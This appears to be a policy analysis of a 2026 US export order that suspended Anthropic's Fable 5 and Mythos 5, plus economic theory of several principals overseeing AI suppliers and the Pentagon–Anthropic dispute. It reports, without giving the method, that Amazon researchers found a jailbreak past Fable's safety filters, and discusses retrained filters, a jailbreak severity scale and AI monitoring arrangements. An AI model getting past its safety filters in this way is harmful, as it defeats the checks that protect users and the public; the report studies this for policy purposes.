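At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes a copy obtained by Bloomberg and reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans in the United States could still lawfully use the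 models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone.

Anthropic could revoke access directly on its own services, but on Bedrock it had to go through AWS. At 9:26 p.m. Washington time, AWS wrote in a public notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves a copy of the notice. Customers of Google's and Microsoft's clouds also lost access. By about 10 p.m., Fable was offline, while Anthropic's older models kept running.

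### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

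The version without the filters became available again first because officials could approve a short list of organisations to use it. They couldn't do that for a product with hundreds of millions of potential users.

Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, his letter said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after almost 19 days, and to the cloud platforms soon after.

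### Who knew a user's nationality?

A hosted model may answer a request within seconds, and the company running it may know very little about the sender. By contrast, someone shipping a machine abroad usually has a buyer, an address and time to apply for a licence.

Suppose an American company had used Fable through Bedrock in a programming tool, and one of its engineers in Texas was an Indian citizen on a work visa. The order covered her, because a "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Her employer probably knew her status. AWS could see that a request came from her employer's account, and Anthropic could read the request, but neither would learn from the request that she was on a visa.

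| Party | What it could usually know | What it would often not know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The accounts of its direct customers, and the prompts it kept | Users' citizenship or immigration status, and who was behind a business's request |
| Cloud provider | Which business account sent the request, and which region handled it | Which employee or member of the public wrote it |
| Customer | Its own employees' legal status | The status of people who used its products, and sometimes which of its tools called Fable |

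The last gap arises because some software automatically switches to a developer's latest model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools and automated agents for hidden connections to either model.

To preserve Americans' access, the customer would have had to check each user's nationality and pass the result, through the cloud provider, to whoever could block the request, and nobody could build a system for that in an evening. The Pentagon already restricts some cloud work to "US persons", but that requires a provider to screen only a limited number of its own staff in advance. The exemption of 26 June avoided most of the difficulty by approving organisations and covering their foreign employees, so nobody had to check each person's nationality.

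### Is an answer from a model an export?

US export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters take effect without public consultation, and the department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June 2026 letter unprecedented.

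Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power does not obviously explain a ban on Canadians and Britons.

It is harder to say whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights stay on the provider's machines and the user gets only an answer. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the existing law didn't cover it.

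The government could reply that enough answers can give away the technology. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with Fable as a release of its technology.

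Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote before the letter became public. He suggested that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to build a cyberweapon. This fits the government's worry much better, but it supports controls only on dangerous answers, and Fable also produced harmless ones, such as marketing copy. To justify blocking the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents two readings, one of which supports the government by treating advanced AI as exactly the kind of technology export law exists to govern. That may be true of the weights, but it doesn't settle whether letting someone use the model without receiving the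 weights counts as an export.

Controlling only the weights would have been legally simpler and not affected ordinary users. But it would also have denied access to the weights to some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, who might have been needed to fix the filters.

No court had ruled on the order before the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress had asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies, as the law on emerging technologies requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

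### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters article republished by iTnews, reported that Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would obtain the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, said the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are probably right, if Lutnick stated the legal test but not the facts that met it.

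David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, added to the government's case, saying that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Another official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a small hole in Fable's filters mattered because of the abilities those filters restricted, and finding one within days of launch suggested there could be others.

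Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had not reached those abilities. It gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, which made the claim easier to test. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that Fable's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary.

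The jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no such filters to bypass and went only to selected customers. The government's reported worries about Chinese access would explain that better. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists them among the reasons for the order. But Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, and if officials suspected one Glasswing member, they could have asked the company to remove it, as they had before.

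Critics also objected to the process. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that the White House had chosen voluntary review ten days earlier and then used a much less accountable power. CEPA, a think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt the people defending computer networks. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Amodei had called for such a power that month, with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order lacked a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

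### Government access before the next release

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic will provide staff and computing power to help them test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. The company will also tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. These commitments are voluntary, and the published terms don't specify how long the evaluators will have or what happens if they object.

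Another developer had already gone further in practice. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limited launch a short-term step.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about how much ability the technique added, so a shared scale will help only if they also agree on who does the scoring.

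The cloud arrangement also changed with a later version, Fable 5.1. AWS staff review the retained prompts for that version, and Anthropic does not need to receive them, according to an AWS announcement that HKU SPACE reposted as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Bedrock customers regained some privacy from Anthropic, and AWS became responsible for detecting misuse of a model it did not train.

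## Why several principals fail to coordinate

Everyone involved in the Fable dispute wanted a useful model that attackers couldn't easily misuse. The CIA and the Air Force both wanted photographs of the Soviet Union, and nobody at Los Alamos wanted a drum to burst. Personal dislike and poor judgement explain some of what went wrong, but economists have shown that people who share a goal and make no mistakes can still get a bad result if each considers only their own gains and losses.

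### Several principals, one agent

A principal who can't watch an agent work can still pay the agent according to results. Most theory about such payment assumes a single principal. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) worked out what changes when several principals each act alone.

Several principals can come to share an agent in two ways. In delegated common agency, they choose the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through one broker. An integrator that works for two agencies is in this position. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already makes decisions that affect several parties, and each tries to influence those decisions, as state and federal governments do when they tax the same company. Anthropic was closer to this position in June 2026, when its customers wanted access to Fable and the Commerce Department could punish it for giving foreigners that access.

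In the model, each principal offers the agent a payment for each possible result. The principals all see the result, but none sees what the agent did to produce it. The agent adds up the offers and either chooses the action that suits it best or turns the work down.

One principal can cancel another's incentive because the agent cares only about the total of what the principals offer. Suppose one customer offers a contractor a $1 million bonus for finishing early, and a second customer, who cares more about reliability, sets a $1 million penalty for finishing early. The contractor then has the same incentives as before either offer. The principals stop changing their offers only when none of them wants to change the total.

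Bernheim and Whinston found that the principals together offer the least that would get the agent to take the action they end up with, but that it is often the wrong action. Under some technical conditions, when better results take more effort, the agent works less hard than the principals would jointly want. Each principal in effect compares the full extra cost of encouraging more effort with only its own share of the gain, which is a third if there are three principals.

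The loss from acting separately disappears if the agent already prefers what the principals jointly want, doesn't mind which action it takes, or doesn't mind risk. In those cases, cooperating principals would lose nothing from being unable to see the agent's work. So acting separately causes a loss where hidden work is already a problem. Hidden work is normal in classified AI, because the agency can't see how the developer trained the model and the developer often can't see how the agency uses it.

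Bernheim and Whinston also suggest two remedies. The principals can bring in a "principals' principal", who rewards them according to the result but never deals with the agent. Or they can make all their offers to an intermediary, who then makes a single offer to the agent, as long as the principals don't go around the intermediary. The committee that settled the CORONA dispute in 1965 loosely resembled the first remedy. It decided how to divide work and research money among the agencies, and left the agencies to deal with the contractors.

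### A safeguard worth 12 that nobody buys

Parties who run a system together face a similar problem when they must pay for something that protects all of them. Suppose an agency, a developer and a cloud provider could buy a monitoring system for $6 million. It would save each of them $4 million in expected losses, whoever paid for it. Together they would save $12 million and be $6 million better off.

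| Number who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No payers | 0 | 0 |
| One | 6 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Three | 2 | 2 | No non-payers | 6 |

If neither the developer nor the cloud provider pays, the agency loses 2 by buying the system alone. If one of them pays, the agency gains 1 by sharing the cost but 4 by staying out. If both pay, it gains 2 by paying too but 4 by staying out. So the agency does better by refusing, whatever the others do. If the developer and the cloud provider reason the same way, nobody buys the system, even though each would have gained 2 if all three had paid.

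The parties can escape this by signing an agreement that takes effect only if all three pay. Each party then gains 2 by signing and nothing by refusing. If the agreement needs only two parties to pay, any two would gain from signing, but each would rather let the other two pay, so all three may wait for the others to sign.

Unequal stakes can also solve the problem. If the agency would save 7, the developer 4 and the cloud provider 1, the total is still 12, but the agency now gains 1 by buying the safeguard alone for 6. The agency may resent that the other two are protected for free, but it is still better off than with no safeguard.

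Real parties seldom know these numbers. They have to guess how much they would lose in an incident that hasn't happened, and each has a reason to give a low figure when the others ask it to contribute. From outside, it is hard to tell a party that wants to free-ride from one that honestly thinks the safeguard is useless.

### When nobody can tell whose work failed

When several agents work together and the customer sees only the combined result, their pay can depend only on the team's total output, as Border explains in the notes *Moral hazard in teams*. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses how this affects their incentives. Suppose three firms split their earnings equally, and one of them could earn the team an extra dollar by spending 50 cents more on its part of the work. It would receive only 33 cents of that dollar, so it doesn't spend the 50 cents.

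Holmstrom's solution needs someone outside the team to control the money. Partners who share their earnings always pay out exactly what they earned. An outsider can pay out less after a bad result, so that every firm loses more than its share of the shortfall. That can make the extra 50 cents worth spending. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that this doesn't generally produce the best level of effort if the team's members dislike risk. A small subcontractor would probably dislike it, since one bad result that was mostly another firm's fault could ruin it.

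When an analyst on a classified network gets a wrong answer, the fault may be in the model's training, the integrator's search software, a filter or the agency's own documents. If the agency sees only the answer, it can't tell which supplier to blame, so every supplier has less reason to spend money on its part. A detailed log of each query would narrow down the cause, though it wouldn't show why the model misread a passage. Investigators established who had contributed what to the burst drum at the waste repository, but only through a scientific study that finished the following year.

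### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Better contracts would prevent many of these problems, but no contract can cover everything. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) examine who decides the matters a contract leaves out. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then finds it could profitably sell more. The contract doesn't mention a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. This right to decide is called residual control, and Grossman and Hart practically define ownership as having it.

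In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers first put time and money into their relationship in ways that no contract can specify, such as setting up a well-run business. Later, once it is clear what they need from each other, they bargain over it. Grossman and Hart assume that both managers know the same facts and that bargaining costs nothing, so the managers always make the sensible decision. For example, if a second print run is worthwhile, it happens no matter who owns the press.

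Ownership affects how profit is divided. For example, a printer who owns the press can refuse to run it, and can therefore demand more of the profit from a publisher. The publisher expects this and invests less at the start, as the printer would if the publisher owned the press. The owner can't promise to interfere only when that would help, because nobody could describe those occasions in advance. Any choice of owner weakens someone's incentive to invest, so control should go to the party whose investment matters more.

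A government with full control over its copy of a model could safely build software around it and train thousands of people to use it, but the developer would then have less reason to adapt the next version to the government's needs. If the developer kept control, the government might hesitate to depend on a model that the developer could change without its consent. The Pentagon's any-lawful-use term moves residual control over uses to the military, while OpenAI says it has kept "full discretion" over its filters. It is hard to say which party's investment matters more. The developer's is probably larger, but the developer also invests for many other customers.

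The assumptions of Grossman and Hart's model don't suit secret work very well. Anthropic and the Pentagon did not know the same facts, and they bargained for three months over two uses without agreeing. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that the parties can also make bad decisions at the second stage if renegotiation is costly. The evidence for their theory comes partly from a very different field, the study of how companies organise production across borders. *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, by Antràs, surveys this research and describes the results as suggestive.

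### Four failures and how well the cases fit them

| Failure | Example | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Lockheed answered to the CIA for CORONA's payload and to the Air Force for the whole system, and the two gave it incompatible orders. | The agencies were also competing to run future satellites, and CORONA had some of its best months during the quarrel. |
| Too little monitoring | Several organisations could have stopped the waste drum that burst in 2014, and each could assume that another had checked it. | They may have been mistaken about the danger rather than trying to avoid the cost of a check. |
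| Withheld information | Microsoft told the Pentagon that it used escorts but left out that some of the engineers they escorted were in China. | A supplier can hide things from a single customer too. |
| Mutual vetoes | Anthropic refused two uses of Claude and the Pentagon refused a contract that ruled them out, so each could block a deal. | The Pentagon could buy other models, so Anthropic could withhold only its own. |

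The CIA withheld raw telemetry from the CORONA spy satellites because it feared losing ground to the Air Force. A principal with no rivals would not have had that reason for secrecy.

The shutdown of Fable doesn't fit any of the four very well, because the Commerce Department acted alone and the companies coordinated well once they had an order. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon could lead to a mutual veto over a blocked request, but no such dispute is publicly known.

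A more serious limit of common agency theory is that it includes only the gains and losses of the principals and their agent, so an arrangement can count as efficient even if it badly harms everyone else. Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's contract with Google and Amazon, is an example. The contract reportedly took away the companies' right to suspend the service, which leaves the parties little to disagree about. They could cooperate perfectly while people under surveillance bore the harm.

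### More committees, less influence for Congress

Political scientists have tested some of these ideas on US federal agencies, which answer both to the president and to Congress. Congress supervises them through committees, often many of them. After the attacks of September 2001, an official commission urged Congress to put one committee in each chamber in charge of homeland security. Instead, 108 committees and subcommittees came to oversee the new Department of Homeland Security.

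Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, examined whether having so many overseers gives Congress more control or less. They sent a survey to 6,690 federal executives in 2007 and 2008, and 2,225 of them, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of it. The executives estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency and rated how much influence the committees and the White House each had over its policy decisions. The researchers subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's, which gave a scale from −4 (Congress dominates completely) to +4 (the White House does).

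Clinton and colleagues found that the White House had relatively more influence where more congressional committees were involved. Across agencies, moving from "1–2" committees to "3–4" was associated with a shift of 0.22 towards the White House, almost a third of a standard deviation. Among executives within the same agency, the shift was only 0.07 to 0.09. The result held after they controlled for the agency's political leaning, the number of policy areas it covered and its importance to President Bush's programme. The party that controlled Congress didn't seem to offset the effect of having more committees.

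The causation could also run the other way, with Congress assigning more committees to agencies that the White House already dominates. But congressional rules largely fix the committees' responsibilities in the short run, and Clinton and colleagues found that agencies where White House involvement was growing did not report more committees. This evidence makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

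The survey measured what executives believed during a single Congress, in which Democrats faced a Republican president. It measured the balance of influence between Congress and the White House, so it can't show whether agencies with many overseers made more mistakes or wasted more money. It also couldn't establish why having more committees went with weaker congressional influence. The committees may have wanted different things, or they may have agreed but found it too much trouble to act together. In a rough test, the number of committees mattered and the distance between their political views did not, but the researchers call this evidence weak.

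*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) shows in theory that principals can fail to coordinate even when they agree. In its model, two legislative overseers want the same project from an agency. The agency knows how much the project needs to cost, but the overseers don't. Either overseer can pay for an audit, and both learn the result.

If an audit always reveals the truth, one is enough. But neither overseer will pay for it if it costs more than it is worth to either of them alone, even if it is worth more than its cost to both together. The monitoring system in the earlier example had this problem, because it cost 6 and would have saved one party only 4, although the joint saving was 12. An overseer may still pay if it gets an extra benefit, such as publicity for exposing waste.

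The overseers also lose when no audit succeeds and they have to rely on incentives. A single overseer who didn't know the agency's true costs would ask for somewhat less effort than if it knew them, to avoid overpaying an efficient agency that pretends to be inefficient. Two overseers each make this reduction separately, so the agency's effort falls short by twice as much, at least in simple versions of the model.

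### Why overlap can help

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication and overlap in government in a 1969 article, and Jonathan Bendor developed the idea in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. Engineers install a second pump in case the first fails, and an organisation can duplicate its checks for the same reason. If two inspectors each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred will get past both.

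The inspectors' mistakes do have to be unrelated. If the second inspector only reads the first one's report, the pair still miss one fault in ten. The waste repository had this problem in 2014, when it accepted the drum based on the laboratory's records. By contrast, the State Department had its own alert and log in 2023, and it noticed an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. Amazon's researchers ran their own tests on Fable and found a hole in Anthropic's filters. The State Department and Amazon each had something of their own to protect, so they didn't need anyone to share the cost.

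Gailmard's model also shows when a second audit is worth having. If one audit finds the truth half the time, adding a second independent one raises the chance that at least one finds it from 50% to 75%. If the first audit works 90% of the time, the second adds only nine percentage points and may not be worth its cost.

Better audits can leave overseers worse off. Suppose the truth is worth 100 to each of two overseers and an audit costs 20. If each audit has a 70% chance of success, a second audit is worth 21 to the overseer who pays for it, so both pay. They learn the truth 91% of the time, and their joint gain after costs is 142. If the success rate rises to 75%, a second audit is worth only 18.75, so only one overseer pays. They then learn the truth 75% of the time, and their joint gain falls to 130. In a related result from 2003, which Gailmard cites, Michael Ting concluded that duplicating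 agencies doesn't necessarily make a bureaucracy more reliable, because each agency can leave the work to another.

Rival principals can also stop one another from abusing a system. An official will find it harder to use a model illegally if someone outside the agency can see the logs or refuse to take part. This protection is weak when the official can choose whom to ask. *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson 2017) argues that US intelligence agencies "forum shop" among their many overseers for the one most likely to give them the answer they want, while the overseers neglect their duties. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to switch suppliers in a similar way, by moving its recordings from Microsoft to Amazon.

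When several parties each have a veto, they block more legitimate requests than one party would, even if all of them do their jobs. Suppose three parties review every request to a model, any of them can block it, and each makes the wrong decision one time in ten, independently of the others. Only one harmful request in a thousand gets through, but the three also block 27% of the legitimate ones. Blocking that many may be justified when the requests are to launch a weapon, but not when they are to summarise a report.

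Extra overseers help when they gather their own evidence, have their own reason to pay for it, and can report what they find to someone with the power to act. They help most when individual checks are unreliable and a missed error is much worse than a false alarm. A single principal, or several who have agreed to act as one, does better when one good check would be enough but is too expensive for any party alone, when decisions must be quick, or when the parts of a system have to fit together.

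A system can need a second organisation to check for faults but only one to give orders. The 1966 rules for CORONA, a US spy satellite programme, met both needs by letting the Air Force see the payload data but not act on it, so the contractors still had one set of orders. Such rules are less useful against abuse, because an observer who sees something wrong still needs a way to stop it.

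## How money and dependence shape each party's choices

A company paid a fixed price keeps every dollar it saves. If its contract doesn't specify how carefully it must guard a key or read a log, it may save money on that work at the customer's expense. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used this problem to explain when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. They started from Grossman and Hart's idea of residual control, and their main example was prisons.

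### Savings that the contract doesn't forbid

In their model, whoever runs a prison can pursue two kinds of ideas. One kind, such as hiring cheaper guards, cuts costs but also lowers quality. The other improves quality. The contract is too vague to rule out either kind, and neither party could prove the effect on quality in court.

A private contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps all the savings, while the government bears any loss of quality. The contractor earns money from an improvement only if it persuades the government to pay more, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for either kind of change and gets at most half of the net gain.

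Suppose c(e) is the saving from cost-cutting effort e, b(e) is the harm that effort does to quality, and β(i) is the net gain from quality effort i. The two sides together do best when the last dollar of each kind of effort brings in exactly a dollar, so that c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1. The contractor cuts costs too much, stopping at c′(e) = 1, because it doesn't pay for the harm to quality. It also improves quality too little, stopping at ½β′(i) = 1, because it gets only half of the gain. The public manager does too little of both, stopping at (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, where λ is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose by replacing the manager.

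Suppose the job is monitoring an AI system. The table compares two ideas, in millions of dollars, and sets λ at one half.

| | Hire cheaper reviewers | Build a better alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to work out the idea | 1 | 1 |
| Saving in running costs | 3 | 0 |
| Effect on the government | −2.5 | 3 |
| Joint result after effort | −0.5 | 2 |
| Contractor's own gain | 2 | 0.5 |
| Public manager's own gain | −0.875 | −0.25 |

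The contractor pursues both ideas, the better alarm and the cheaper reviewers, while the public manager pursues neither. The government and the contractor are still 1.5 better off in total, because the benefit of the alarm exceeds the loss from using cheaper reviewers. If nobody could think of a better alarm, the public manager would be the better choice.

Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors are always cheaper in this model, but their work may be better or worse. They favour private firms for weapons, because a buyer can specify and test a weapon's performance and because invention matters a great deal. They lean towards public employees for prisons, because a buyer can't specify in a contract exactly how good a guard must be.

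An agency can test a sensitive AI model's answers before buying it, much as it would test a weapon, but it can't easily test whether a contractor's staff will notice something odd in a log next year.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles Microsoft's digital escorts. ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey by underbidding a competitor, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers ESMOR should hire, but the company found it could hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. At Microsoft, the rules required escorts to be US citizens or other "US persons", but this did not ensure that they understood the commands they were copying.

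Other cases in which money affected security fit the theory less well. When Microsoft charged extra for detailed logs, customers who didn't pay could see what they were missing. The consortium at Los Alamos was reimbursed for its costs, so it gained little by buying a cheaper absorbent, though its fee gave it a reason to keep waste shipments on schedule.

The theory also leaves out a supplier's reputation. A cloud provider that suffers a breach may lose other customers, so it has some reason to spend more on security than its contracts require. The evidence from prisons is also thin. A Tennessee study counted 214 injuries at a private prison, compared with 21 and 51 at two public ones. But the prisons may have reported injuries differently, and the study rated all three highly.

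### Who pays whom

The table lists the main payments and commitments among the government, the developers and the cloud providers. Most of the amounts are ceilings or promises, and actual spending may be much lower.

| From | To | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Prototypes, under awards made in June and July 2025 | Up to $200 million each |
| Civilian agencies | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | AI assistants, under offers made in August 2025 | $1 or less per agency |
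| The Pentagon | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Cloud services, under a programme that began in December 2022 | Up to $9 billion between them |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Investment | $8 billion by March 2026, at least $13 billion by June |
| Google | Anthropic | Investment | $3 billion by March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Investment, agreed in November 2025 | Up to $5 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Computing, agreed at the same time | $30 billion |

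The March figure for Amazon comes from Digital Today, and the figure for Google comes from *Google and Microsoft affirm Anthropic's accessibility outside defense* (2026), a news item from the stockbroker Motilal Oswal.

A dollar doesn't cover the cost of serving an agency, so the developers presumably hoped officials would get used to their products and pay more later. By October 2026 the General Services Administration was advertising a 40% discount on Claude, a much more ordinary price. A developer that charges a dollar also has little immediate reason to provide monitoring the agency didn't ask for, unless it expects the monitoring to win it a bigger contract.

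The cloud providers get some of their investment back as sales. The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban* reports that Anthropic planned to use about 500,000 of Amazon's own chips at an $11 billion data centre campus that Amazon built for it. Amazon also earns money when its customers use Claude through Bedrock. So if Anthropic loses customers, Amazon can lose money as an investor, a supplier of computing and a reseller.

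The providers have also invested in companies that compete with one another or with the providers themselves. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and agreed to invest in Anthropic a month later. Google has invested in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's own Gemini models. All three big providers can therefore earn money from several developers, while a developer depends heavily on customers choosing its model.

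### A small contract and a much larger threat

The Pentagon could not have put much pressure on Anthropic by threatening to cancel their agreement. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement came to about 0.7% of that. The share is now even smaller because Anthropic's revenue has since grown several times over.

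Exclusion from every military contractor could cost Anthropic far more than the agreement was worth. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company feared that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn from the agreement in a year.

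Anthropic made that estimate itself, assuming it could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. Judge Lin's injunction prevented most of this from the end of March. But by then, more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

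The Pentagon had far more power over Anthropic through other companies' purchases than through its own. This helps explain why Hegseth threatened a designation instead of only a cancellation. His threat also put at risk the business of many contractors who had no part in the dispute.

Revenue alone doesn't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's term, since accepting it would have looked safer to a company interested only in that year's sales. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Principles may also help a business by attracting employees and customers. Scientific American reports that Altman faced a "massive internal and public backlash" over OpenAI's deal before the company added its limits on surveillance. A developer therefore has to consider what its staff and the public will accept, as well as what the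 Pentagon wants.

### How the cloud providers reacted

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The formal notice was narrower, and all three decided they could keep doing business with both.

Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the rule and that it could continue working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It kept Claude available in its office software, its programming service GitHub and its AI Foundry to everyone except the Pentagon. Google kept selling Claude through Vertex AI, and Amazon through Bedrock and GovCloud, as The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports.

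*Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reports that Amazon also helped customers move their Pentagon work to other models "on its cloud". This suited Amazon, because it could still charge for the computing whichever model they used. It had a much larger interest in keeping Claude available to its other customers.

The day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) filed a brief asking Judge Lin to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It disclosed that it was both a major military contractor and a partner of Anthropic, and that it had built Claude into products it sold to the Pentagon.

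Microsoft's best argument was that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its contractors no time. A contractor would have to search its products for Claude, rebuild some of them and show that the new versions still met its contracts. If no other model could do the job, the contractor would have to ask the Pentagon for a waiver or a change to the contract. Microsoft also warned that companies would have to plan for the possibility that the government would suddenly exclude any of their partners.

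Microsoft's brief also took a position on the original dispute, saying that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous weapons, since it would still allow a drone to choose and kill a target in a war that people had started. Microsoft could therefore support Anthropic in court without committing itself to the same limits. GeekWire's *Microsoft's brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance* described the filing as a sign of closer ties between the two companies and of Microsoft's willingness to oppose the government at important moments.

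In April, four trade associations whose members include Amazon and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit case. The law firm that had represented Microsoft wrote the brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which describes terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and weeks spent working out what officials' social media posts meant. The associations predicted that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and eight large companies signed new Pentagon agreements within weeks.

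Investing in Anthropic didn't make the cloud providers reliable allies. Nolan reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the security bypass that preceded the export order of June 2026. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House.

### What it takes to replace a model

The Pentagon had to get security approvals for the new model and remove Claude from each piece of software that used it, according to Scientific American. Former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

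Kahn also worried about users' habits. People accustomed to Claude may at first look for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. The heaviest users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate workarounds for Claude.

The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline. Mondaq gives the final deadline as 30 September, almost seven months after the removal order of 5 March. There is no reliable public figure for the financial cost. Microsoft listed engineering, purchasing, legal and administrative costs but gave no amounts.

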